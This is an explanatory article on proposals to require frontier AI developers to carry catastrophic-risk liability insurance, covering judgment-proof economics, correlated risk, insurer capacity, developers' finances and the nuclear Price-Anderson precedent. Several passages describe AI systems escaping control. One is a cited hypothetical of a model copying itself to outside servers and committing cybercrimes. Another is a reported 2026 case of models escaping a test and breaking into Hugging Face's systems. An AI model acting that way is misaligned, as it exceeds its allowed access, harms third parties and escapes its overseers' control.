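# Mandatory catastrophic-risk insurance for frontier AI developers

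## What the requirement would be and why it is proposed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several legal scholars and insurance specialists want the law to let these companies operate only if they first show that money is available to pay for a catastrophe they might cause. In most versions of this mandate, the developer would have to hold liability insurance, under which an insurer promises to pay the people the developer harms. A mandate can also allow another financial guarantee, such as a bond, a letter of credit or a trust fund. American airlines, nuclear plant owners and most drivers already operate under mandates, but the one for AI is still a proposal.

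The harms in question fall mainly on third parties, people who neither built the system nor chose to use it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. By contrast, when a chatbot invents a refund policy, the customers who lose money complain or leave, so the developer already has a commercial reason to fix the fault.

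Proposals differ on how much cover to require and when. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested compulsory insurance for both training and deploying advanced systems. The required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Trout would ask a few leading developers for at least $2 billion of cover. Insurance that began only at release would not cover accidents during testing, and one remedy is to apply the requirement to the training run itself. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would charge a compulsory government fee for every run above a set amount of computing power. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers to require continuous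 insurance through yearly policies covering the whole company, with the insurer reassessing the risk for each new frontier training run.

Mandatory insurance also depends on developers being liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance will stop tracking the risk if courts or legislatures excuse developers from paying for that harm. Advocates therefore tend to pair compulsory cover with strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused whether or not the defendant was careless. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, combines the two and adds a cap on what the developer can owe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model strict-liability bill based on the premise that one failure could do more damage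 than any insurer can absorb, which would leave part of the harm uninsured.

### How a liability policy works

A liability policy is a contract, usually for a year, under which a company pays a premium and the insurer pays any damages the company comes to owe, up to a limit. Insurers often quote the premium as a percentage of the limit, so $5 million for a $1 billion limit is 0.5 per cent. Trout puts typical rates at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber insurance and 0.3 to 3 per cent for policies covering technology companies' professional errors. The company pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible. Policies also exclude some kinds of loss entirely, and war and nuclear harm are standard exclusions. The limit may apply to the whole year or to each claim, which matters when one fault injures many people. Under a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim, 50 lawsuits over a single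 data breach count as one claim, so the insurer pays no more than $5 million for all of them.

Few insurers want to carry a very large limit alone, so brokers build cover in layers. Suppose a developer has a $50 million deductible. One insurer covers the next $200 million of losses, a second covers the $250 million above that, and a third covers the next $500 million, up to a total loss of $1 billion. After a $700 million loss, the developer pays $50 million, the first two insurers pay their full $200 million and $250 million, and the third pays $200 million. Losses reach the upper layers less often, so each dollar of cover there usually costs less. The developer pays for any losses above $1 billion.

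Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to cover losses on the policies they sell. The insurer with the $200 million layer might keep $50 million of it and pay reinsurers to take the rest. This spreads a loss across more companies, but the same reinsurer may cover part of several policies that look separate.

Insurers base a premium on the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and add expenses, profit and a charge for uncertainty. They rely on pooling many separate risks. An insurer with 1,000 unrelated clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss, should expect about ten losses a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Capital of about $20 million will nearly always cover them. If all 1,000 clients instead rely on the same AI model, and one flaw in it would strike them all together, the insurer faces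 what is called a correlated risk. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but there is now a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, and the insurer needs enough capital to cover that loss.

### A $10 billion company and a $100 billion harm

The main economic argument for compulsory insurance is that some companies could not pay for the damage they might cause. A company is judgment-proof when its assets are less than what a court could award against it, and even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is great enough.

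Suppose a developer worth $10 billion does work that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million because the company can lose no more than it has. A safety measure that costs $300 million and halves the chance of disaster would avert $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying from society's point of view. It would save the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The same gap distorts the decision to go ahead with the work at all. A project that earns $400 million is attractive to owners who face an expected loss of $100 million, even though its expected harm is $1 billion.

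The standard model of this problem comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), in which care that costs *x* lowers the probability *p(x)* of a harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable company with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises roughly *x + p(x)y*, because it can lose only *y*. It stops spending when its last dollar of care saves it one dollar of expected loss, though that dollar prevents *h/y* dollars of expected harm, or ten dollars for the $10 billion company. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one gives it no more reason to take care. Weil, in the magazine Noema, gives this as the reason ordinary damages work badly against the largest risks.

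The case for making insurance mandatory is that such a company will not solve the problem by insuring voluntarily. Full cover against the $100 billion harm would cost at least $1 billion, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave to its victims. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass a critical level.

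### What has to be true for compulsory cover to help

A mandate makes a company pay a premium now for losses that it would otherwise never pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law leads the person to buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000. Insurance also increases the reward for care, provided that the insurer adjusts the premium to the risk. Reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves the uninsured person $100 in expected liability and the insured person $500 in premiums.

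Whether the developer buys the $300 million safety measure depends on how much cover the mandate requires. If its assets and cover together had to reach the full $100 billion, the measure would lower its expected costs by $500 million, so the developer would buy it. If the total had to reach only $30 billion, the measure would lower its expected costs by $150 million, so the developer would still refuse. This partial mandate would be a real improvement, because it triples the weight the developer gives to the risk, but it would be too small to get the developer to buy a worthwhile precaution.

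All of this depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the company is. Shavell proves that when the insurer can do so, the best insurance requirement does better than the best minimum-assets rule. A minimum-assets rule keeps the poorest parties out, but it gives those who remain no new reason to take care. It also excludes some parties whose activity is worth its risks. In the 1986 paper's example, a chemical plant has expected losses of about $100,000. Its operator might be willing to pay that sum but not own the $2 million that a regulator demands.

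Insurance can lead people to take less care when the insurer cannot observe their precautions. This is moral hazard, and Shavell describes two ways it can arise. The first is that cover reduces what the insured stands to lose. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability would lose the full $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. The second, less familiar effect concerns people whom an accident would bankrupt with or without a policy. If the same person pays a $30,000 premium and then causes $1 million in harm, they have only $170,000 left to lose, instead of $200,000. In an earlier example, Shavell imagined an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could do $1 billion of damage. With a $1 billion policy, the utility might skip extra inspections or better staff training if neither affected its premium, whereas without insurance its own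 $200 million would be at risk.

When insurers cannot observe how much care is taken, compulsory insurance works better if care makes little difference and the aim is to discourage activities that are not worth their risks, while minimum asset requirements work better if the activity is worthwhile and care matters most. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh let people control the size of the harm instead of its probability, and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could then be best. Companies, unlike the individuals in these models, may be able to borrow against future profits. If they can, as Shavell notes, a high premium need not shut out a worthwhile business, and full compulsory cover is then desirable as long as insurers can observe care.

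According to Weil, an insurer could observe the computing power an AI developer uses in training, the results of its capability and safety tests, and the scope of deployment. It would be harder to observe whether the developer's staff take a worrying test result seriously when a release is due. Shavell's 1986 paper drew a similar distinction between safety devices, which an inspector can verify cheaply, and behaviour, which is much harder to check. There is real-world evidence of moral hazard in car insurance, where a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which Trout cites, found strong evidence of it as more drivers took out cover.

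### Paying victims, pricing risk and inspecting

An insurance mandate might help ensure that victims are paid, make developers bear the cost of the risk they create, or give private insurers a financial reason to inspect developers. Advocates usually hope for all three, but a design that achieves one can fail to achieve the others.

If the only aim were to compensate victims, which takes only a reliable source of money, a public fund or insurance that potential victims bought for themselves might work better than mandatory liability insurance. Liability is an expensive way to deliver compensation. Shavell cites an American survey in which victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid out, with lawyers taking much of the rest. The United States already has a public fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed charge per barrel. But careful oil companies pay the same charge as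 careless ones, and Trout counts such funds among the forms of insurance with the worst moral hazard.

A charge can make developers face the cost of risk even if it never funds a payout. Trout proposes a tax-like fee on each training run that would rise with the estimated danger. It would apply even to the risk of human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. A premium based only on the scale of a company's operations can achieve part of this, because it gives the company a reason to do less of the risky activity, though not to do it more carefully.

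How well an insurer works as an inspector depends on how much of its own money is at risk. An insurer that stands to lose money can inspect the company, set conditions, raise the price or refuse to renew. It may also pay for research. American car insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But an insurer can also reduce its payouts without reducing the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Trout, who is more hopeful, cites their finding that insurers have hired lawyers who help clients conceal damaging information. Strict liability makes this tactic less useful, since a company that owes damages regardless of fault gains little by merely looking careful. An insurer also has little reason to inspect for losses far above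 its policy limit. As Weil acknowledges, a catastrophe that exceeded the insurer's capital would leave it as unable to pay the damages as its client.

Which purpose matters most depends partly on how rich the developer is. In 2024 Trout treated judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay all the damages it owes, as the central problem. By 2025 Trout no longer thought so, because the most cover any company could buy was perhaps $20 billion, while the largest technology companies had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout now considered other distortions more serious: the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and a "winner's curse", in which the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An outside insurer might correct these even for a company that could pay its own damages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence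 Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the company did not fund the article.

The argument holds for harms that insurers can cover. A company worth $500 billion also could not pay in full for a $1 trillion harm, and $20 billion of cover would raise the share of the damage it takes into account only from 50 to 52 per cent. The same cover raises the share from 10 to 30 per cent for a $10 billion company facing a $100 billion harm. A mandate therefore puts most of its financial pressure on smaller developers, and the case for applying it to the largest ones rests largely on inspection.

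### Whose money stands behind the promise

The form of the guarantee decides whether there is an inspector at all.

| Form | Who pays the victims | Outsider with a reason to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance from an independent company | The insurer, up to the limit | The insurer |
| Trust fund or deposit | The developer, from money already set aside | Nobody |
| Bond or letter of credit | A bond company or bank, which then reclaims the money from the developer | The issuer, mainly to check that the developer can repay |
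| Self-insurance | The developer, from its own funds | Nobody |
| Captive | An insurance company that the developer owns | Nobody, unless the captive buys reinsurance |

Money that a developer posts in advance is secure for victims, and it avoids the moral hazard of insurance because the developer's own wealth is at stake. But a developer that locks up $1 billion loses the use of the whole sum, whereas a $1 billion policy at a 5 per cent premium would cost $50 million a year.

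Self-insurance is even cheaper for a rich company, and some mandates allow it. The United States requires airlines to cover at least $20 million per aircraft for harm to people and property on the ground. An airline may meet this rule by setting aside its own funds, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. That can secure payment, but it brings no new capital and no outside judgment. A captive has the same weakness, though it is less obvious because a captive issues real policies and can buy reinsurance directly. Large corporations commonly use captives to satisfy insurance mandates. Because a captive shares its parent's interests, Trout would not let a developer meet an AI mandate through one that insures nobody else.

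### Capacity, price and availability

Shavell's model assumes that a competitive insurance industry will sell the required cover at a fair price, and that the state knows how large the harm would be and how precautions change its probability. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for frontier AI.

Insurers may not have enough capital to cover many losses at once. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much, and that no private pool of capital could cover such a loss.

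Another question is whether anyone can set a defensible premium. Leaving expenses aside, an annual premium of 1 per cent of the policy limit breaks even if a loss of the full limit happens once in 100 years. If the true rate is once in 20 years, the insurer is charging a fifth of the proper price and the developer has too little reason to be careful. If it is once in 1,000 years, the developer is paying ten times too much. Insurers have no record of losses from AI catastrophes that would let them tell which rate is right.

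If the law required cover that nobody sells, developers would have to stop the activity, and the mandate would amount to a ban. When a developer slows down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, Weil sees that as the system working. This is persuasive when the premium reflects the risk, but much less so when insurers offer no cover because they lack data or capital, since their absence is then no evidence that the danger outweighs the benefit. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail at coverage limits much above $500 million, and thinks a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory.

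## The cover Anthropic and OpenAI hold, and how much insurers can supply

Anthropic has warned investors that insurance might not cover a severe AI incident. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before a planned public share sale. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company wrote that a single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover catastrophic harm. Capacity is the total cover that insurers are willing and able to sell for a risk. Anthropic also doubted that insurers have the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

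The warning in the prospectus does not prove that any insurer has turned Anthropic away, because companies list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. A better guide is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a class action over copyrighted works used to train its Claude models. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. How much Anthropic itself had to pay was still unclear in May 2026, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). The shortfall does not show how much cover Anthropic had, because insurance can fall short either when the limit is too low or when the policy excludes the claim, and liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

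The bill was so large because one practice affected about 500,000 works, at $3,000 each. Anthropic must pay another $3,000 for every further work on the final list, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). The plaintiffs gave up only their claims about conduct before 25 August 2025, and they can still sue if Claude's answers infringe their copyright. Anthropic's insurance fell short on a familiar kind of legal claim, without any catastrophe, and the company could face such claims again.

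According to Sellers, Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to repay someone else's legal losses with no upper limit. The large developers indemnify their business customers against intellectual property claims but accept much less responsibility for other harms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $1 million in that period and lost $50 million through a faulty model could recover only $1 million. These limits do not bind third parties, who never signed the contract.

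### OpenAI's $300 million and the plans to self-insure

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk through the insurance broker Aon, according to unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in October 2025. CSIS still used that figure in 2026. It is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and less than a sixth of the $2 billion that Trout would ask a leading developer to carry. Kevin Kalinich, a senior Aon executive, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so its filing, unlike Anthropic's, gave the public no information about its insurance.

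EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. Captives bring in no new capital, and CSIS points out that they also do nothing to build an insurance market. If every developer insures itself, outside insurers gain no experience of the risk, and the companies that use the models find it no easier to buy cover.

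An incident in July 2026 raised the question of who pays when a developer harms another company and no contract covers the harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power for shared defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. The damage was small, since the models did not touch customer data. But Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion first and ask for help afterwards. A company in its position would have to win a lawsuit before a developer's liability insurer owed it anything, though strict liability would make that lawsuit easier to win.

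### What insurers are excluding and what they sell

Developers also hold ordinary business policies, three of which Trout considers relevant. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance might pay if an AI agent gives a customer false information or writes faulty code. General liability insurance might pay if a model inside a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies might pay if a model makes a data breach worse. Most of these policies do not mention AI, and insurers call this "silent" cover. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so brokers in 2025 expected silent cover to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far.

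Insurers did not charge for that risk, and many now want to exclude it. More than 60 applied in 2026 to add AI exclusions to their policies, according to CSIS, and the news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG obtained the wording but said it had no current plans to apply it. Still, Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies.

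One widely used measure overstates insurers' retreat from AI risk. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a grid of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight types of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these would be excluded for any technology, because each type of policy covers only its own kind of loss. An employment policy, for example, does not cover patent disputes. Claims for bodily injury and property damage, the kinds closest to a catastrophe, were still insurable under two of the eight types.

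The new AI exclusions change little for the largest harms, because older exclusions already remove much of that cover. War and nuclear harm are standard exclusions, and Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies also exclude the failure of critical infrastructure. If a legislature required $2 billion of insurance without specifying what it must cover, a developer could comply with a policy that pays nothing when an AI system shuts down a power grid.

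A few specialists sell cover written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a particular AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate. Armilla AI sells up to $25 million of cover for mistakes such as false statements by a model, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, sells up to $50 million. Testudo Global, which entered the market in January 2026, covers lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI. According to CSIS, limits in this specialist market are at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Reaching $2 billion would take 40 policies of the largest size. Most of these products insure businesses that use AI, against losses far smaller than a catastrophe.

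Insurers have reasons to start small. AI has already led to payments as different as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid after its chatbot misinformed a passenger and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of losses that vary this much would depend mostly on whether the sample included one enormous case. Insurers also know little about the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier systems, because developers restrict access to the strongest models and public tests have become too easy to tell models apart. A mandate would not supply the missing record of losses, but it could help insurers evaluate the models, since a developer that cannot operate without insurance has to show its insurer what the insurer asks to see.

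### How much the industry could put behind one company

The largest single policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies combine several such policies, and Trout bases a ceiling of about $20 billion on this practice. OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5 per cent of that. The gap suggests that insurers are unwilling to take on AI risk rather than short of money to cover it, at least up to a few billion dollars.

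American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to the regulators' report that Trout uses. An insurer's surplus is its assets minus everything it expects to owe. Spread across the whole industry, a $20 billion loss would use up less than 2 per cent of it. But the same surplus has to back the country's policies on homes, cars, factories and hospitals. Trout estimates very roughly, from the premiums insurers collect, that insurers have promised between $30 trillion and $45 trillion in total under those policies, or about $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. They can promise this much only because very little of it falls due in the same year.

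Insurers limit how much they could lose on any one client. For example, an insurer with $10 billion of surplus that risked no more than 2 per cent of it on a single developer could offer $200 million of cover. A $20 billion programme would need 100 insurers of that size, with a combined surplus of $1 trillion, nearly as much as the entire American industry has. All of them would have to accept the same risk at the same time, but foreign insurers and reinsurers could take some of it, as could investors in catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster occurs.

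A single failure of a developer's model could lead to claims on several policies from the same insurer. Besides the developer, the insurer might cover hospitals and banks that rely on the model, and companies that criminals attack with it. A careful insurer would count all these claims together against its $200 million, so each insurer can offer the developer less cover as more businesses use the model.

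### Four ways to insure $10 billion

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies of $100 million each, and each policy has a 1 per cent chance a year of a total loss. The insurer has promised up to $10 billion and should expect to pay out an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than five will occur in only about one year in 2,000, so capital of $500 million is enough in all but those years. If one event would cause all 100 losses together, the average payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to survive that event.

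That difference affects the price, because investors want a return on the money they put at risk. If they want 10 per cent a year, premiums have to bring in $50 million on top of the expected losses for the independent policies, and $1 billion for the linked ones. Ignoring expenses, the premium is 1.5 per cent of the limit for independent policies and 11 per cent for linked ones, even though the clients are no more dangerous.

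A shared AI model pushes insurers towards the second case. Thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few models for hiring, lending, health care and legal research. If one of those models tends to make a particular error in diagnosis, every hospital that relies on it may make that error too. Similarly, in 2024 a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at many organisations at once. Kalinich has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

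A copied exploit has much the same effect. Once someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, others can try it on every company that uses the model. They can also move quickly. Gallagher Re estimated that the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Attacks that would once have reached different victims in different years can now reach them all within one annual policy term.

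Policies would not always pay out together, because companies use the same model for different tasks and some have staff who would catch its mistakes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also correct or withdraw it within hours, though it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded. But even a small shared risk can determine how much capital an insurer needs. Suppose nine-tenths of each client's 1 per cent annual risk is independent, and the remaining tenth comes from a single event that strikes every client. That event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, or once in 1,000 years. An insurer that wants to survive all but one year in 2,000 must be able to cover that event, so it still needs $10 billion.

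Insurers would struggle to supply mandatory cover for frontier developers even if the developers shared no risks, because there are so few of them. Suppose the insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, again $10 billion in total, and each again has an independent 1 per cent chance of a total loss. Two or more developers would have total losses in about one year in 1,000. The insurer therefore needs $4 billion to cover two total losses, eight times as much as it needs for the 100 smaller policies.

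| Policies sold | Capital needed to survive all but about one year in 2,000 | Yearly premium, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 policies of $100 million, all independent | $500 million | 1.5 per cent |
| 5 policies of $2 billion, all independent | $4 billion | 5 per cent |
| 100 policies of $100 million, one-tenth of the risk shared | $10 billion | 11 per cent |
| 100 policies of $100 million, all failing together | $10 billion | 11 per cent |

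Real insurers would do better than this because they can combine AI policies with cover for unrelated risks, such as storms and shipping, so the same capital supports both. This favors spreading AI cover thinly across large, diversified insurers and reinsurers. But an insurer with a small share of the loss has less reason to pay for a close inspection of the developer.

### Whether the developers could pay for themselves

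This shortage's effect on deterrence depends on how much the developers could pay without insurance. In 2025, Trout examined what would happen if each company suddenly owed $20 billion, about the most insurers could cover.

| Developer | Finances in Trout's 2025 estimates | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
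| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Not from cash; it would depend on investors |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; backed by Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; yearly revenue of about $2 billion | Probably not, unless it could raise more money |
| Mistral, Cohere | Yearly revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Probably not |

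Trout's view of xAI relies partly on Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion. But shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts. Musk could choose whether to rescue xAI after a disaster, so victims could not count on his money as they could on an insurance policy.

Anthropic's position has changed completely since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 per cent of that. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting rule that required it to record a loss as its shares rose in value, because it had issued notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. On these figures, Anthropic is not judgment-proof at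 $20 billion and could even pay a $100 billion judgment.

Less information is available about OpenAI. In November 2026 it was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That makes it more plausible than in 2025 that investors would help OpenAI pay $20 billion. But a valuation is a poor substitute for cash because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. A disaster large enough to produce a huge court judgment could also drive away customers, bring new regulation and destroy much of that value just when the company needed to raise money.

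A developer's cash may not reach the people it harms, because the company can spend it or owe it to others. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If Anthropic went bankrupt, people it had harmed would normally have to share its assets with its other unsecured creditors. If it had $131 billion left, and owed $100 billion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers for broken contracts, each group would receive about 44 cents on the dollar. The victims would get $44 billion, even though $131 billion would have been enough to pay them in full. The proceeds of a liability policy would generally go to the victims alone, so compulsory cover can benefit the public even when the developer looks rich.

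Its effect on a rich developer's incentives is much weaker. A $20 billion policy adds little against a $1 trillion harm, and Anthropic already has its own money at stake for a harm of $20 billion or less. Trout concluded that the largest developers could pay damages up to the amount insurers can cover, and this is now true of Anthropic too, at least while the boom lasts. Trout expected the start-ups' fortunes to be volatile, and a slump could quickly reverse the change.

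The old argument still applies to the smaller developers, but they would find the cover hardest to afford. At the 5 per cent premium in the example of five developers, $2 billion of insurance would cost $100 million a year. That is as much as Cohere's yearly revenue in Trout's estimates, and more than three times Mistral's.

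## Nuclear power: compulsory cover shared by the whole industry

American electricity companies ran into a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when they wanted to build nuclear reactors. A bad accident could have bankrupted any of them. Insurers had no record of past accidents to price from, and there were too few reactors for ordinary pooling to work. An insurer covering five reactors might collect premiums for decades and then pay out more than that for one accident.

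In 1956 a group of insurers formed a pool in which each member takes a fixed share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million of cover. Until then no American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the nuclear liability insurance in the United States. A member with a 5 per cent share of a $500 million policy can lose at most $25 million, because members do not cover each other's defaults. In 2019 the pool had 23 member companies with a combined surplus of more than $300 billion. They kept about two-thirds of the risk that year, and most of the rest went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which is an insurer owned by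 its policyholders.

Two further arrangements let each insurer know how much one accident could cost it. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a member of the pool does not also have to pay for contaminated homes and shops through its ordinary policies. The pool's policy also protects anyone who contributed to the accident, such as the maker of a faulty pump, so claims against several companies draw on a single limit. An insurer of frontier AI lacks this protection today, and one model failure could lead to claims on several of its policies. Copying the nuclear arrangement would mean excluding AI catastrophes from every policy except the developer's and sending the claims to the developer's insurer. The AI exclusions that insurers introduced in 2026 remove the old cover without putting a developer's policy in its place.

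Congress made the insurance compulsory in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act. The Act added $500 million of government money to the pool's $60 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. The cap amounts to a subsidy because operators owe nothing for harm above it. Owners of large reactors must buy as much cover as private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". If insurers become less willing to sell, the required amount falls and the public carries the remaining risk, so a shortage of cover does not become a de facto ban on nuclear plants.

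That private cover did not keep up with inflation over sixty years, even though there was only one serious American accident in that time. The pool raised its limit in steps from $60 million to $450 million by 2017, but the original $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars. Insurers may have had less reason to offer more once Congress found another source of money. Still, the history gives little support to the hope that the amount of AI cover on offer will grow by itself as insurers gain experience. The pool's current limit of $500 million is also not far above the $300 million that OpenAI has reportedly bought without any mandate.

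### A $10 billion accident, layer by layer

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. Every reactor owner had to promise to pay a charge after a serious accident at any plant, including competitors' plants. Insurers call this a retrospective premium, because the policyholder pays it after the loss. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, private insurance and the promised charges together exceeded $560 million, and the government's indemnity for large operating reactors ended.

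The current amounts come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide | Share of a $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy for the site | American Nuclear Insurers and its reinsurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective charge | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion | $9.5 billion, or $100 million a reactor |
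| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million a reactor | About $750 million | Nothing |
| Further relief | Taxpayers, if Congress agrees | No fixed amount | Nothing |

An owner with ten reactors would pay $1 billion towards this accident, even if all ten were running perfectly. The money would arrive slowly, because in 2020 an owner could be charged at most about $20.5 million per reactor a year. At that rate, paying each reactor's $100 million would take five years. Until then, victims would depend on the $500 million from the site's policy, unless someone lent money against the later payments. American Nuclear Insurers also promises up to $30 million to cover owners who fail to pay after an accident, which is less than a third of one reactor's share.

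The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the private policy and the retrospective charge together at $15.5 billion, and the surcharge brings the total to a little over $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage. The American system would cover about 8 per cent of a loss that size. Congress has committed to consider whether victims need further relief, but not to pay any particular sum.

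In 2020 the system could provide $13.4 billion, more than the next ten largest national schemes combined. Almost all of that would have come from the retrospective charge. Because owners pay this charge only after an accident, Congress avoided the difficulty of finding investors to put up the money in advance and of working out a fair premium for the risk. In 2019 each reactor paid a flat $30,000 a year, mainly for administration and the small guarantee against default.

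The charge gives a reactor's owner very little reason to take care. If the owner reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, that would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the owner only about $100,000 in expected charges, because the other 94 reactors' owners would pay the rest. The risk of losing the plant itself gives the owner a much better reason to be careful. Cleaning up Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, took about 12 years and cost $973 million, and the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. An AI developer may have less of its own to lose, because an attack on a power grid would not damage the model that helped someone carry it out.

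### What the insurers paid after Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island, in March 1979, is the only serious accident to have tested the American system. The insurance pool had $140 million available. According to the NRC, help was ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money. Some sent back several thousand dollars. The pool later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

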